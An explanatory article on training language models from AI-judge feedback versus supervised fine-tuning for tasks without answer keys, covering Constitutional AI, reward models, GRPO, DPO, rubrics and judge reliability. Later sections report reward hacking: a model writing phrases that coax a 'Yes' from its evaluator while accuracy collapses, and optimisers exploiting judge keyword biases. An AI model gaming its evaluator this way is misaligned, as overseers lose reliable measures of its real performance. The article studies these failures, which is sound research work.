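# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback on tasks without ground truth: comparison with supervised fine-tuning and effects on output diversity

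## What does it mean for a task to have no ground truth?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on the judgements of another AI model. The model in training writes several answers to a request, an AI judge scores or compares them, and training makes the highly rated answers more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is simpler. A teacher, either a person or a stronger model, supplies example answers, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. Both are part of post-training, which follows a model's first long stage of learning to predict text from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, divides post-training into three types. SFT gives a model the question-and-answer format, preference fine-tuning uses comparisons between answers to adjust style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and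 reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems that a program can mark. RLAIF grew out of preference fine-tuning, and Lambert traces the name to Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI.

Ground truth is a reference answer or a check that settles whether an output is correct. For the product 17 × 24, a program can compare the output with the reference answer, 408. For a function that sorts a list, a unit test can run the function on known inputs and report a pass or a fail. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) writes such a check as V(x, y), which returns 1 or 0 for a prompt x and an answer y. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward. The paper argues that the true objective in creative writing or summarisation is a hidden quality for which no such V exists. Developers instead use an approximate evaluator, often another language model. The paper lists three drawbacks: the evaluator's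 biases enter the training, its competence limits how good the trained model can become, and scoring each answer takes compute.

### Three ways to lack an answer key

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task non-verifiable when the criteria for judging it are subjective, as with aesthetics and creativity. That definition is too narrow to cover what developers ask of models, and it hides differences between tasks that matter when an AI judge scores the outputs.

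The request "Write a metaphor about time" has many equally good answers. A reader may prefer calling time a river to calling it a pickpocket or a glacier, but nobody thinks the others are mistakes. Requests like this are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) filtered a large log of real chatbot conversations and had a language model sort the queries, which classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as having a single valid kind of response. Checking responses to open-ended requests against a list of acceptable answers can fail because the list may leave some out. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a long line of work on question answering in which such lists were systematically incomplete, so correct answers were marked wrong, and it finds the same gaps when a language model writes the list.

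Competent people disagree about ethical questions such as whether a doctor may help a terminally ill patient to die, and unlike the readers of metaphors, they think the other side is mistaken. Such questions may or may not have a correct answer, but nobody has a procedure that settles them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) places ethical deliberation among the tasks with no mechanically checkable answer. When people label answers to such questions, a judgement that one answer is better depends partly on who made it. Annotators also disagree about everyday requests. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements on each item, and the annotators often split over which of two responses was better. Because these were ordinary open-ended queries, the split is better evidence about differences of taste than about moral disagreement among experts.

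Other tasks have an answer, but checking it takes too long. A long research report on whether a drug prevents strokes might contain 200 sourced claims, most of them plainly true or false. At ten minutes a claim, one report takes about 33 hours to check. According to Lambert, the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used 31,000 prompts. Checking one report for each prompt would take roughly a million hours. A judge that reads only the text can't replace this checking because, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* notes, a fabricated but plausible step looks the same as a valid one. Checking claims also covers only part of a report's quality. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) lists factuality, relevance, completeness, organisation and style among the dimensions of quality in open-ended work, and only factuality comes close to having an answer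 key, even with unlimited time for checking.

These cases should be kept apart because a judge's faults show up differently in each. If the judge passes a false claim in a research report, a spot check of twenty claims may expose the error. If it consistently favors one side of an ethical dispute, checking the facts won't reveal an error, so one has to compare its leaning with the range of views that people hold. The metaphor is the hardest case. Suppose the judge always rates the river slightly above the glacier. No single verdict is wrong enough for anyone to object, but a model trained on thousands of such verdicts may stop using the glacier metaphor.

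### Answer distributions and policies

That last point depends on how a language model produces text. The model does not look up an answer. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Suppose that after "Time is a" the model gives "river" a probability of 0.6 and "thief" 0.2, with the remainder spread thinly over other words. Over a hundred runs from that point, about sixty will continue with the river. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

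$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the part of the answer already written. The model's answer distribution for a prompt is the set of all possible answers, with the probability the model assigns to each.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps each situation to probabilities over actions. A thermostat's policy, for example, maps a temperature to "heater on" or "heater off". Lambert explains that for language models, the prompt is the situation and the complete answer is a single action that receives one score. The policy is therefore the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers.

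### What one example answer can teach

SFT adjusts the model so as to lower the negative log-likelihood of the example answer y*:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

This is the pretraining loss with the prompt left out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. It is the right loss for a question like 17 × 24, because all the probability should go to 408.

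Suppose ten metaphors are equally good and the training example uses one of them, the river. A policy that gives each of the ten a probability of 0.1 has a loss of −ln 0.1, about 2.3, while a policy that always produces the river has a loss of zero. The loss therefore favors the policy with no variety. It also depends only on the probability of the exact example, so the first policy would have the same loss if it put the remaining 0.9 on gibberish instead of the nine other good metaphors.

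This results from the training data as well as the formula. If a hundred people each wrote a metaphor for the same prompt, the policy with the lowest average loss would reproduce their choices in the same proportions. Lambert gives the general result that, for a fixed source of example answers, minimising this kind of loss is the same as minimising a technical measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the source's distribution to the model's. SFT can therefore preserve variety if the data contain it, but a training set often has only one answer per prompt. Even when the teacher is a language model, which has a whole distribution of answers, summing over every possible answer is infeasible, and Lambert describes the standard shortcut of using a single high-probability output in place of the whole distribution.

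A second difficulty is that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity are hard to express as one "correct" response, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. More data would not obviously solve this. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write the ideal one.

### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning applies that suggestion. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, perhaps eight, and a judge scores or ranks them. The update then raises the probability of the better answers and lowers that of the worse ones, and the cycle repeats with fresh answers from the updated policy. Nobody has to write a reference answer, but the method does need a human or automated judge that can tell which answer is best.

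Lambert contrasts the question of who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer, with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where preference has to replace correctness as the standard. The preferred poem may still be bad. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer in such data is only better than the alternative, and that the comparison can be useful for training even if both are wrong. *LLM-as-a-Coach* points out that a judge may identify particular strengths and failures in an answer, but standard reinforcement learning keeps only the final score, so training treats two answers with the same score the same way even if the judge's comments on them differ.

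Left to itself, this procedure may carry the policy far from where it started, towards whatever the judge happens to overrate. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtract a KL penalty from the score:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score r of the policy's own answers, and the second measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and gives the scores less influence.

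### Is judging really easier than writing?

The case for training on scores rests largely on the claim that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind preference data and applies it to both people and AI models. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three gaps between producing and verifying. The computational gap is that a solution, to a puzzle for example, is quicker to check than to find. The factual gap is that recognising a name in a list is easier than recalling it. The aesthetic gap is that someone can recognise great prose without being able to write any.

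To study the factual gap, they fine-tuned four families of open models, each at two sizes, on invented facts. The models could consistently verify a fact before they could produce it, though the gap tended to close with enough exposure to the facts. On aesthetic judgement, they note only that models have preferred stronger models' outputs to their own, and that such outputs are hard to measure objectively. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires an answer key, so the evidence for their argument is thinnest for the tasks where developers most need the judge.

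*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) offers a more theoretical defence. A reward model is fitted to preference labels so that it can score any answer. Passing preference data through one can only lose information, yet in practice reinforcement learning on its scores usually beats fitting the policy to the data directly. The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions, both routes end at the same policy if policies and reward models can express the same functions and the optimisation is exact. After testing several explanations for the difference in practice, mainly on a summarisation task, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues favour one based on the gap between judging and writing. On this account, a good judge is simpler to learn than a good writer, and having the judge narrows the search to policies that are best by some simple standard. They describe this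 as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which seems about right. They say analogous arguments apply to SFT, but their comparison is between two uses of preference data and does not show that AI judgements beat a teacher's example answers.

One objection is that a language model may be little or no better at judging answers than at producing them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared these skills on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions across many subjects, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Picking the right option from a list was much easier than producing an answer. Deciding whether a given answer was correct, without a reference answer, was almost as hard as producing one, and smaller models did worse at it. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds that AI judges seem more effective on questions they can answer correctly.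 Both results come from tasks with correct answers, so applying them to stories is an inference, but they cast doubt on the idea that a model can judge well what it could not have written.

Cost is the other half of the objection. A person needs hours to write a good story and minutes to choose between two, whereas a language model can write one in seconds. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent, but AI has also made written examples cheaper, and he reports that model-written answers have largely replaced human ones in SFT data. A model that can judge answers well can often write good training examples too. It can write each example once for repeated use, while reinforcement learning needs new answers and new verdicts throughout training. The extra expense is justified only if the judge can recognise answers better than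 any the teacher would write, or if correcting the policy's own mistakes improves it more than training it on the teacher's good answers.

### Output diversity, mode collapse and model collapse

Training on a score can change the diversity of a model's outputs as well as their quality. Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ, either for one prompt or across prompts. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the results do not always agree.

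Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's probability on a few answers when others are equally good. The standard illustration has become asking models to write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models fifty times each, and the answers appeared to form two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and dispute that there are two groups. The river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers, followed by a long tail of other comparisons with no distinct second group. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Both studies found that the answers were concentrated, but neither asked people to write metaphors under the same conditions, so the figures don't show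 whether people would have chosen the river less often. Both also tested only finished models, so they don't show which stage of training caused the concentration.

Mode collapse is different from "model collapse", the degradation that can follow when successive generations of models train on machine-written data. In model collapse, rare facts and styles drop out, and small errors build up over generations. Lambert associates it mostly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and reports that mixing in human data, using diverse teachers and filtering for quality largely avoid it. Mode collapse describes a single policy's answer distribution, and one round of training could produce it, even on data written entirely by people.

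Anyone thinking of training a model on an AI judge's scores will want to know whether its answers are better than SFT would have given, whether they are less varied, and whether they match what people do in the many cases where a community has settled on one of several equally good ways of doing things.

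## How does an AI model's judgement become a training signal?

An AI judge produces text and token probabilities, but training requires a number for each answer, or at least a label marking which of two answers is better. There are several ways to convert the judge's output into these forms, most of them derived from Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful outputs. Training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels, which they point out is too many for anyone to read and summarize. They replaced the labels for harm with a "constitution" of 16 short principles.

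The supervised phase starts from a model already trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. The model receives a prompt meant to provoke a bad answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and usually complies. The researchers then instruct it to criticise its answer, and then to rewrite it without the harmful content. They sampled four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. This is SFT in which a language model writes and corrects the examples. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, skipping them made no noticeable difference to how harmless the revisions were.

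In the reinforcement learning phase, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each prompt. A feedback model receives both, labelled A and B, together with a randomly chosen principle for comparing them. One such principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to A and B become the label. Bai and colleagues fitted a reward model to these labels and trained the policy using its scores as the reward.

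Only the harmlessness labels came from AI. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The process started with a helpful model that had also been trained on human feedback, and people wrote the principles and 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless, and only slightly less helpful, than models trained on human labels for both harmlessness and helpfulness. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the AI labels, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. The human labels used to train the rival models were collected earlier, without that instruction, and probably favoured evasive answers. With too much training, the new models became overly harsh or added stock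 phrases to most answers on sensitive topics, such as telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### From two answers to a reward model

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google dropped the human labels altogether and applied the method to summaries and dialogue. Their procedure is a good template for the pairwise approach.

The policy's starting model writes two answers, A and B. The judge receives the request, both answers and some instructions, and has to reply "1" for A or "2" for B. The software reads the probabilities of those two tokens directly instead of having the judge generate a reply. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.72 and "2" has 0.18, with the rest on other tokens. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to one gives answer A a preference of 0.8.

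AI judges often favour an answer because of its position, so Lee and colleagues run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the two scores. If answer A scores 0.8 and then 0.6, the pair goes into the training data with a soft label of 0.7 for A, whereas a hard label would record only that A won.

The next step is to fit a reward model to these labels. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns its scores r for the two answers into a predicted preference:

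$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the reward model currently scores A half a point above B, the predicted preference is 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.5</sup>), or about 0.62. Training compares this with the judge's label p through the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -p\ln \hat P-(1-p)\ln(1-\hat P)$$

With p = 0.7, the loss is 0.7 × 0.474 + 0.3 × 0.974, also about 0.62. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label, which requires a score difference of about 0.85, so training will push the two scores a little further apart and then stop. With a hard label of 1, the gradient at this point would be almost five times as large, and training would keep pushing the scores apart because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

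This explains why Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones in Constitutional AI. When they asked the judge to reason in writing before deciding, its reasoning usually settled on one answer, and the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. They fixed this by forcing every label into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Under the formula above, a label of 0.6 corresponds to a score difference of only 0.41, however confident the judge was.

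Once the reward model is trained, the judge is no longer needed. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty updates the policy to earn higher scores. Lee and colleagues used a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm that raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score is above or below an expected score. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the SFT model.

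### Scoring answers during training

A reward model is trained on answers that an early version of the policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, and the scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. One remedy is to periodically collect new labels and refit the reward model, but this is slow.

In their direct alternative, the judge itself scores every answer from 1 to 10 during training. The software again uses the judge's probabilities, this time to calculate a weighted average. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the answer gets 7.1. Rescaling to a range from −1 to 1 turns that into a reward of about 0.36. The average preserves small differences between answers that would all get a 7 if the judge had to name one number.

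The direct route needs no labelled data set or reward model, but the judge has to evaluate every answer the policy produces, so Lee and colleagues used a much smaller judge to save compute. Putting the judge inside the loop removes the errors that come from copying its judgements into a second model, but the judge's own errors remain.

### Group relative policy optimisation

A score of 7 means little by itself. It may be excellent for a difficult request and poor for an easy one. Many algorithms deal with this by training a second network, called a critic, to predict what score to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic and compares several answers to the same prompt. For a group of answers with scores r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>G</sub>, each answer's advantage is

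$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a judge gives four stories scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update lowers the probability of each token in the worst story and raises the probability of each token in the best. The two average stories have no direct effect. Some software divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation, which changes the ±1.41 to ±1.22; *OR Else* (2026) mentions this convention as one of the things the estimate depends on. GRPO also clips the update to limit how far one batch of answers can move any token's probability.

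The KL penalty acts alongside the advantage. In the simplified case that *DeepSeekMath* analyses, the weight on each token is

$$\hat A_i+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1\right)$$

where the two probabilities are those of the token under the reference model and the policy. If training has halved a token's probability and β is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1, a small push back towards the old value.

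Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1 produce the same advantages as 6, 7, 7 and 8. On a subjective task, such as writing a metaphor about time, small differences in the judge's scores for four answers will therefore move the policy as much as large ones. Lambert describes the same bias for questions with right answers, where it gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers vary little. Dropping the division removes the bias, but he notes that rare successes on hard questions then count for less.

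### Direct preference optimisation

Developers can also train on a judge's preferences without any reward model or reinforcement learning algorithm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the fact that the KL-penalised objective has a known best policy for any given reward. Turning that relation around, one can read a reward off any policy: β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the remaining step, which is to put these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula. The prompt-only term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other, and this leaves

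$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here y<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer, y<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the expression in brackets is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the implied reward difference is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. An implied difference of 0.5, as in the earlier example, requires the relative probability to change by a factor of about 150. Raising the probability of each token in a 200-token preferred answer by 2.5% is almost enough to produce this change.

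The DPO loss doesn't depend on who supplied the label. To use DPO for RLAIF, a developer has a model write pairs of answers, has the judge pick the better answer in each pair, and trains on the results as if people had labelled them. The judge labels every pair before training starts, so this arrangement takes the least compute to run. The pairs can again become stale, because the policy may no longer write the answers they compare. Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh pairs.

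### Rubrics

All of these routes leave open what the judge should look for. A rubric breaks that down into separate criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write one for every prompt, with 7 to 20 criteria such as a fact the answer must contain or a mistake it must avoid. A judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

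$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Take a medical question with one criterion of each type. An answer that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other two, gets 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that misses the essential criterion but meets the other three gets the same score. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to scoring such different answers equally. They use a statistical model from exam scoring, in which each criterion has a difficulty and an ability to separate good answers from bad, and they estimate an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts.

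In their other version, Gunjal and colleagues show the judge the full rubric and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10. This "implicit" version did better overall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 scientific ones, sampling 16 answers to each. Compared with training on ratings from a judge without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key. The larger gain calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation.

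Most of these rubrics also drew on reference answers, so the tasks did have something close to ground truth. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts, the implicit version scored 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers, 34.8% with human-written rubrics and 32.0% when the model had no reference answer to work from. The 32.0% is the relevant figure for stories and opinions, which have no reference answer, and it is barely above the 31.7% from a judge that had no rubric but could compare each answer with the reference. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model research the question first and write criteria from the evidence it finds. That could help with factual reports, but it is harder to see what evidence would determine the criteria for a poem.

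Rubrics are also useful when answers can be checked. Gunjal and colleagues observe that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in mathematics that adds criteria to penalise faulty reasoning behind correct answers. Training with rubrics has also become cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a trial on 402 instruction-following prompts in which judging cost about $12 for the whole run. The average score on prompts outside the training set rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but this result is somewhat inflated because the same prompts were used to select the best version of the model.

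Much of this work comes from companies. Anthropic has published on constitutions, Google on pairwise and direct scoring, and Scale AI, a supplier of training data, on rubrics. Their research experiments don't establish which methods companies use to train commercial models, or for which open-ended tasks.

### A model that judges itself

The policy can also be the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer from 0 to 5 three times to reduce random variation. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO, and the improved model repeated the process with new prompts.

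GPT-4, as an outside judge, compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model won 9.9% of comparisons before any training on its own judgements, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Yuan and colleagues report that it also became better at judging, which matters because a fixed reward model can't improve along with the policy. Mathematics and logical reasoning didn't benefit, and Yuan and colleagues infer that the method mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Under the scoring instructions, an answer earns its fourth point partly for being clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, so training pushes every answer towards that voice.

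Some theory addresses why self-training might work, but only for a narrower case. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines a model's reward for an answer as the log-probability the model already assigns to it. A guarantee about that quantity provides little evidence about a model that reads an answer and applies five criteria.

### Asking a question about the answer

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reduces the rubric to one or two questions general enough for a whole data set, such as "Is the answer correct?" The evaluator reads the prompt and the answer, and the reward is the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of replying "Yes". A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and 0.5 gives −0.69. With several questions or evaluators, the reward is a weighted sum. The update follows GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

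The main tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because its answer key shows whether the judgements lead training astray. A small model that acted as its own evaluator went from about 30% correct to more than 90%, nearly matching a model trained on the answer key. The wording of the evaluator's question mattered in another experiment, where the training prompts included the correct answer. Models learned to justify whatever answer the prompt supplied, even a wrong one. Asking the evaluator whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer prevented this, and the model trained that way still solved more than 80% of problems when the prompt contained a random answer.

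With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made a "Yes" more likely. Averaging the verdicts of four different evaluators didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts largely did, but a task without true answers rules this out, and it also leaves no accuracy curve to show that a collapse has begun. The paper's most open-ended experiment rewarded answers for staying faithful to a supplied text, but its final test still had an answer key. Accuracy on that test was 61.8% with exact-match rewards and 70.4% with the extra question.

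### Another model's token probabilities

In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) feed the policy's answer to a second model, the verifier, and record the probability it assigns to each token, without asking it any question. The average negative log-probability is the cross-model entropy, and the reward is its negative. In their illustration, a thoughtful answer has an entropy of 0.6 and an empty one has 3.4, so the thoughtful answer earns the higher reward (−0.6 against −3.4). In practice, they compute advantages token by token, comparing the answers in a group at each position.

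Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on general instructions. Two AI judges then compared each trained model with its starting point, and the trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Some of that gain does not come from the verifier's judgement. For the smallest Qwen model, a verifier with random weights still produced a win rate of 55.8%, compared with 70.0% for the best real verifier. Gorbett and Shirazi also report that the method matches DPO without using preference labels. It won only 44% of direct comparisons with a DPO-trained model, although the two did about equally well against a third model (36.2% and 37.6%).

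The method is based on the assumption that text to which a capable model assigns high probability is likely to be good. This is often reasonable for factual questions, but for the metaphor about time, the river gets a higher reward than the glacier because it is more expected. A policy trained on this reward alone would score highest by always writing the verifier's most probable answer. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge the risk of mode collapse towards the verifier's typical outputs. They saw no sign of it but did not try long training runs.

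### Written critiques

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy on the judge's written comments as well as its scores. The policy writes an answer, the judge critiques it, and the policy writes a second answer after reading the critique. The aim is to improve the first answer, because users won't supply critiques with their requests.

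One method, self-distillation, treats the revised answer as if it had been a reply to the original prompt alone. The revised answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the first answers. If the first drafts of a story average 5 and every revision scores 8, each revision has an advantage of +3, and training makes it more probable as a first attempt. Ordinary GRPO would compare the revisions only with one another, so every advantage in this case would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the critiques. The supervised phase of Constitutional AI also trained on revised answers, but without using scores to identify which ones were worth imitating. The other method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the critique's text as well as to earn the usual reward.

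Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, with a far larger Qwen model as the critic. On LitBench, a story-writing benchmark scored from 1 to 10, the starting model got 4.20, ordinary GRPO 6.83, feedback modelling 8.40 and self-distillation 8.80. On WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing that the model had not trained on, self-distillation led GRPO by much less, 6.71 to 5.92. AI judges gave all these scores, so they show that critiques help a policy satisfy a judge, but not whether readers would like the stories better. A bare "correct" or "incorrect" did worse overall than a full critique, but Song and colleagues tested this only on logic puzzles and mathematics, where the critic has a definite error to find.

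## How far can an AI judge be trusted when nothing can be checked?

When a task has no answer key, an AI judge's accuracy usually means how often it agrees with people. Researchers show the judge and a human rater the same two answers and count how often both pick the same one. The highest possible score depends on how much people agree with one another. Suppose 70% of readers prefer one story to another. Two readers picked at random will agree about it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that always chooses the majority's favourite will agree with a random reader 70% of the time, and no judge can do better on that pair. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with one another just by picking the majority's favourite.

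People do not fully agree with themselves either. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models side by side, rated each conversation and then ranked the models. The highest-rated model was also ranked first only 68.8% of the time. Answers are more consistent on narrower questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with human graders on specific medical and scientific criteria. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, where 100 is perfect agreement, about the same as human graders score against one another. The same rate of agreement between an AI judge and people could therefore be close to the highest achievable on one task and well below it on another.

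### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. Two judges could each agree with readers on 90% of pairs but have different effects on training. If the first makes its mistakes at random, they largely cancel out over thousands of labels. If the second's mistakes all favour answers that end with a compliment to the user, training on its labels makes compliments more common. Once nearly every answer ends with one, compliments rarely decide a comparison, so the judge's agreement with readers may improve even though the answers are worse.

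*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this by splitting the judge's score into true quality, bias and random noise:

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

Reward hacking, on this definition, is training that raises the average of B. An agreement rate measured before training shows how often B changes a verdict on the answers the policy writes at that point. Training then shifts the policy towards answers with a higher total, and B may be the easiest part to raise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that found a judge's sensitivity to certain keywords without any hint, because copying the keywords was an easier way to score than being more precise.

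### What written criteria leave out

A judge can also fail because nobody has managed to describe to it what people value. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of human preference can be put into words. Its data cover 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from mathematics, software, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour, divided into 42 prediction tasks. The study used decisions people had already made, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many upvotes a story received on Reddit, rather than asking raters for their opinions.

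For each task they built three predictors. A program-only predictor uses checks that a computer can run, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass. A criteria predictor adds qualities that a language model judges from a written description, such as whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages. The full model is a language model trained on the texts and the human decisions, with the criteria scores as extra input. The full model's improvement over the criteria predictor represents the part of shared preference that the criteria miss.

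The measure is AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is then

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5}\approx 57\%$$

and the other 43% is what Spangher and colleagues call the articulability gap. Their full range for this task, after allowing for irrelevant cues in the data, is 34–43%. In peer review, the criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about paper prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Editors' "best of" lists of stories showed no gap at all, and across tasks the gap tended to grow with the number of people taking part in a decision. Crowd taste seems to be harder to write down than expert taste.

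More criteria would probably not close the gap. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC for stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and a statistical estimate of the criteria not yet found puts the limit at 0.668. Across tasks, perfecting the judge's prompts would add at most 0.05, and an ideal judge would add at most 0.031. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge, because they reached it by ruling out other explanations, and it could still include cues that have little to do with quality. However, the test favors written criteria in one respect, because the criteria predictor learned from human decisions how much weight each criterion deserves, whereas the author of a rubric usually has to guess.

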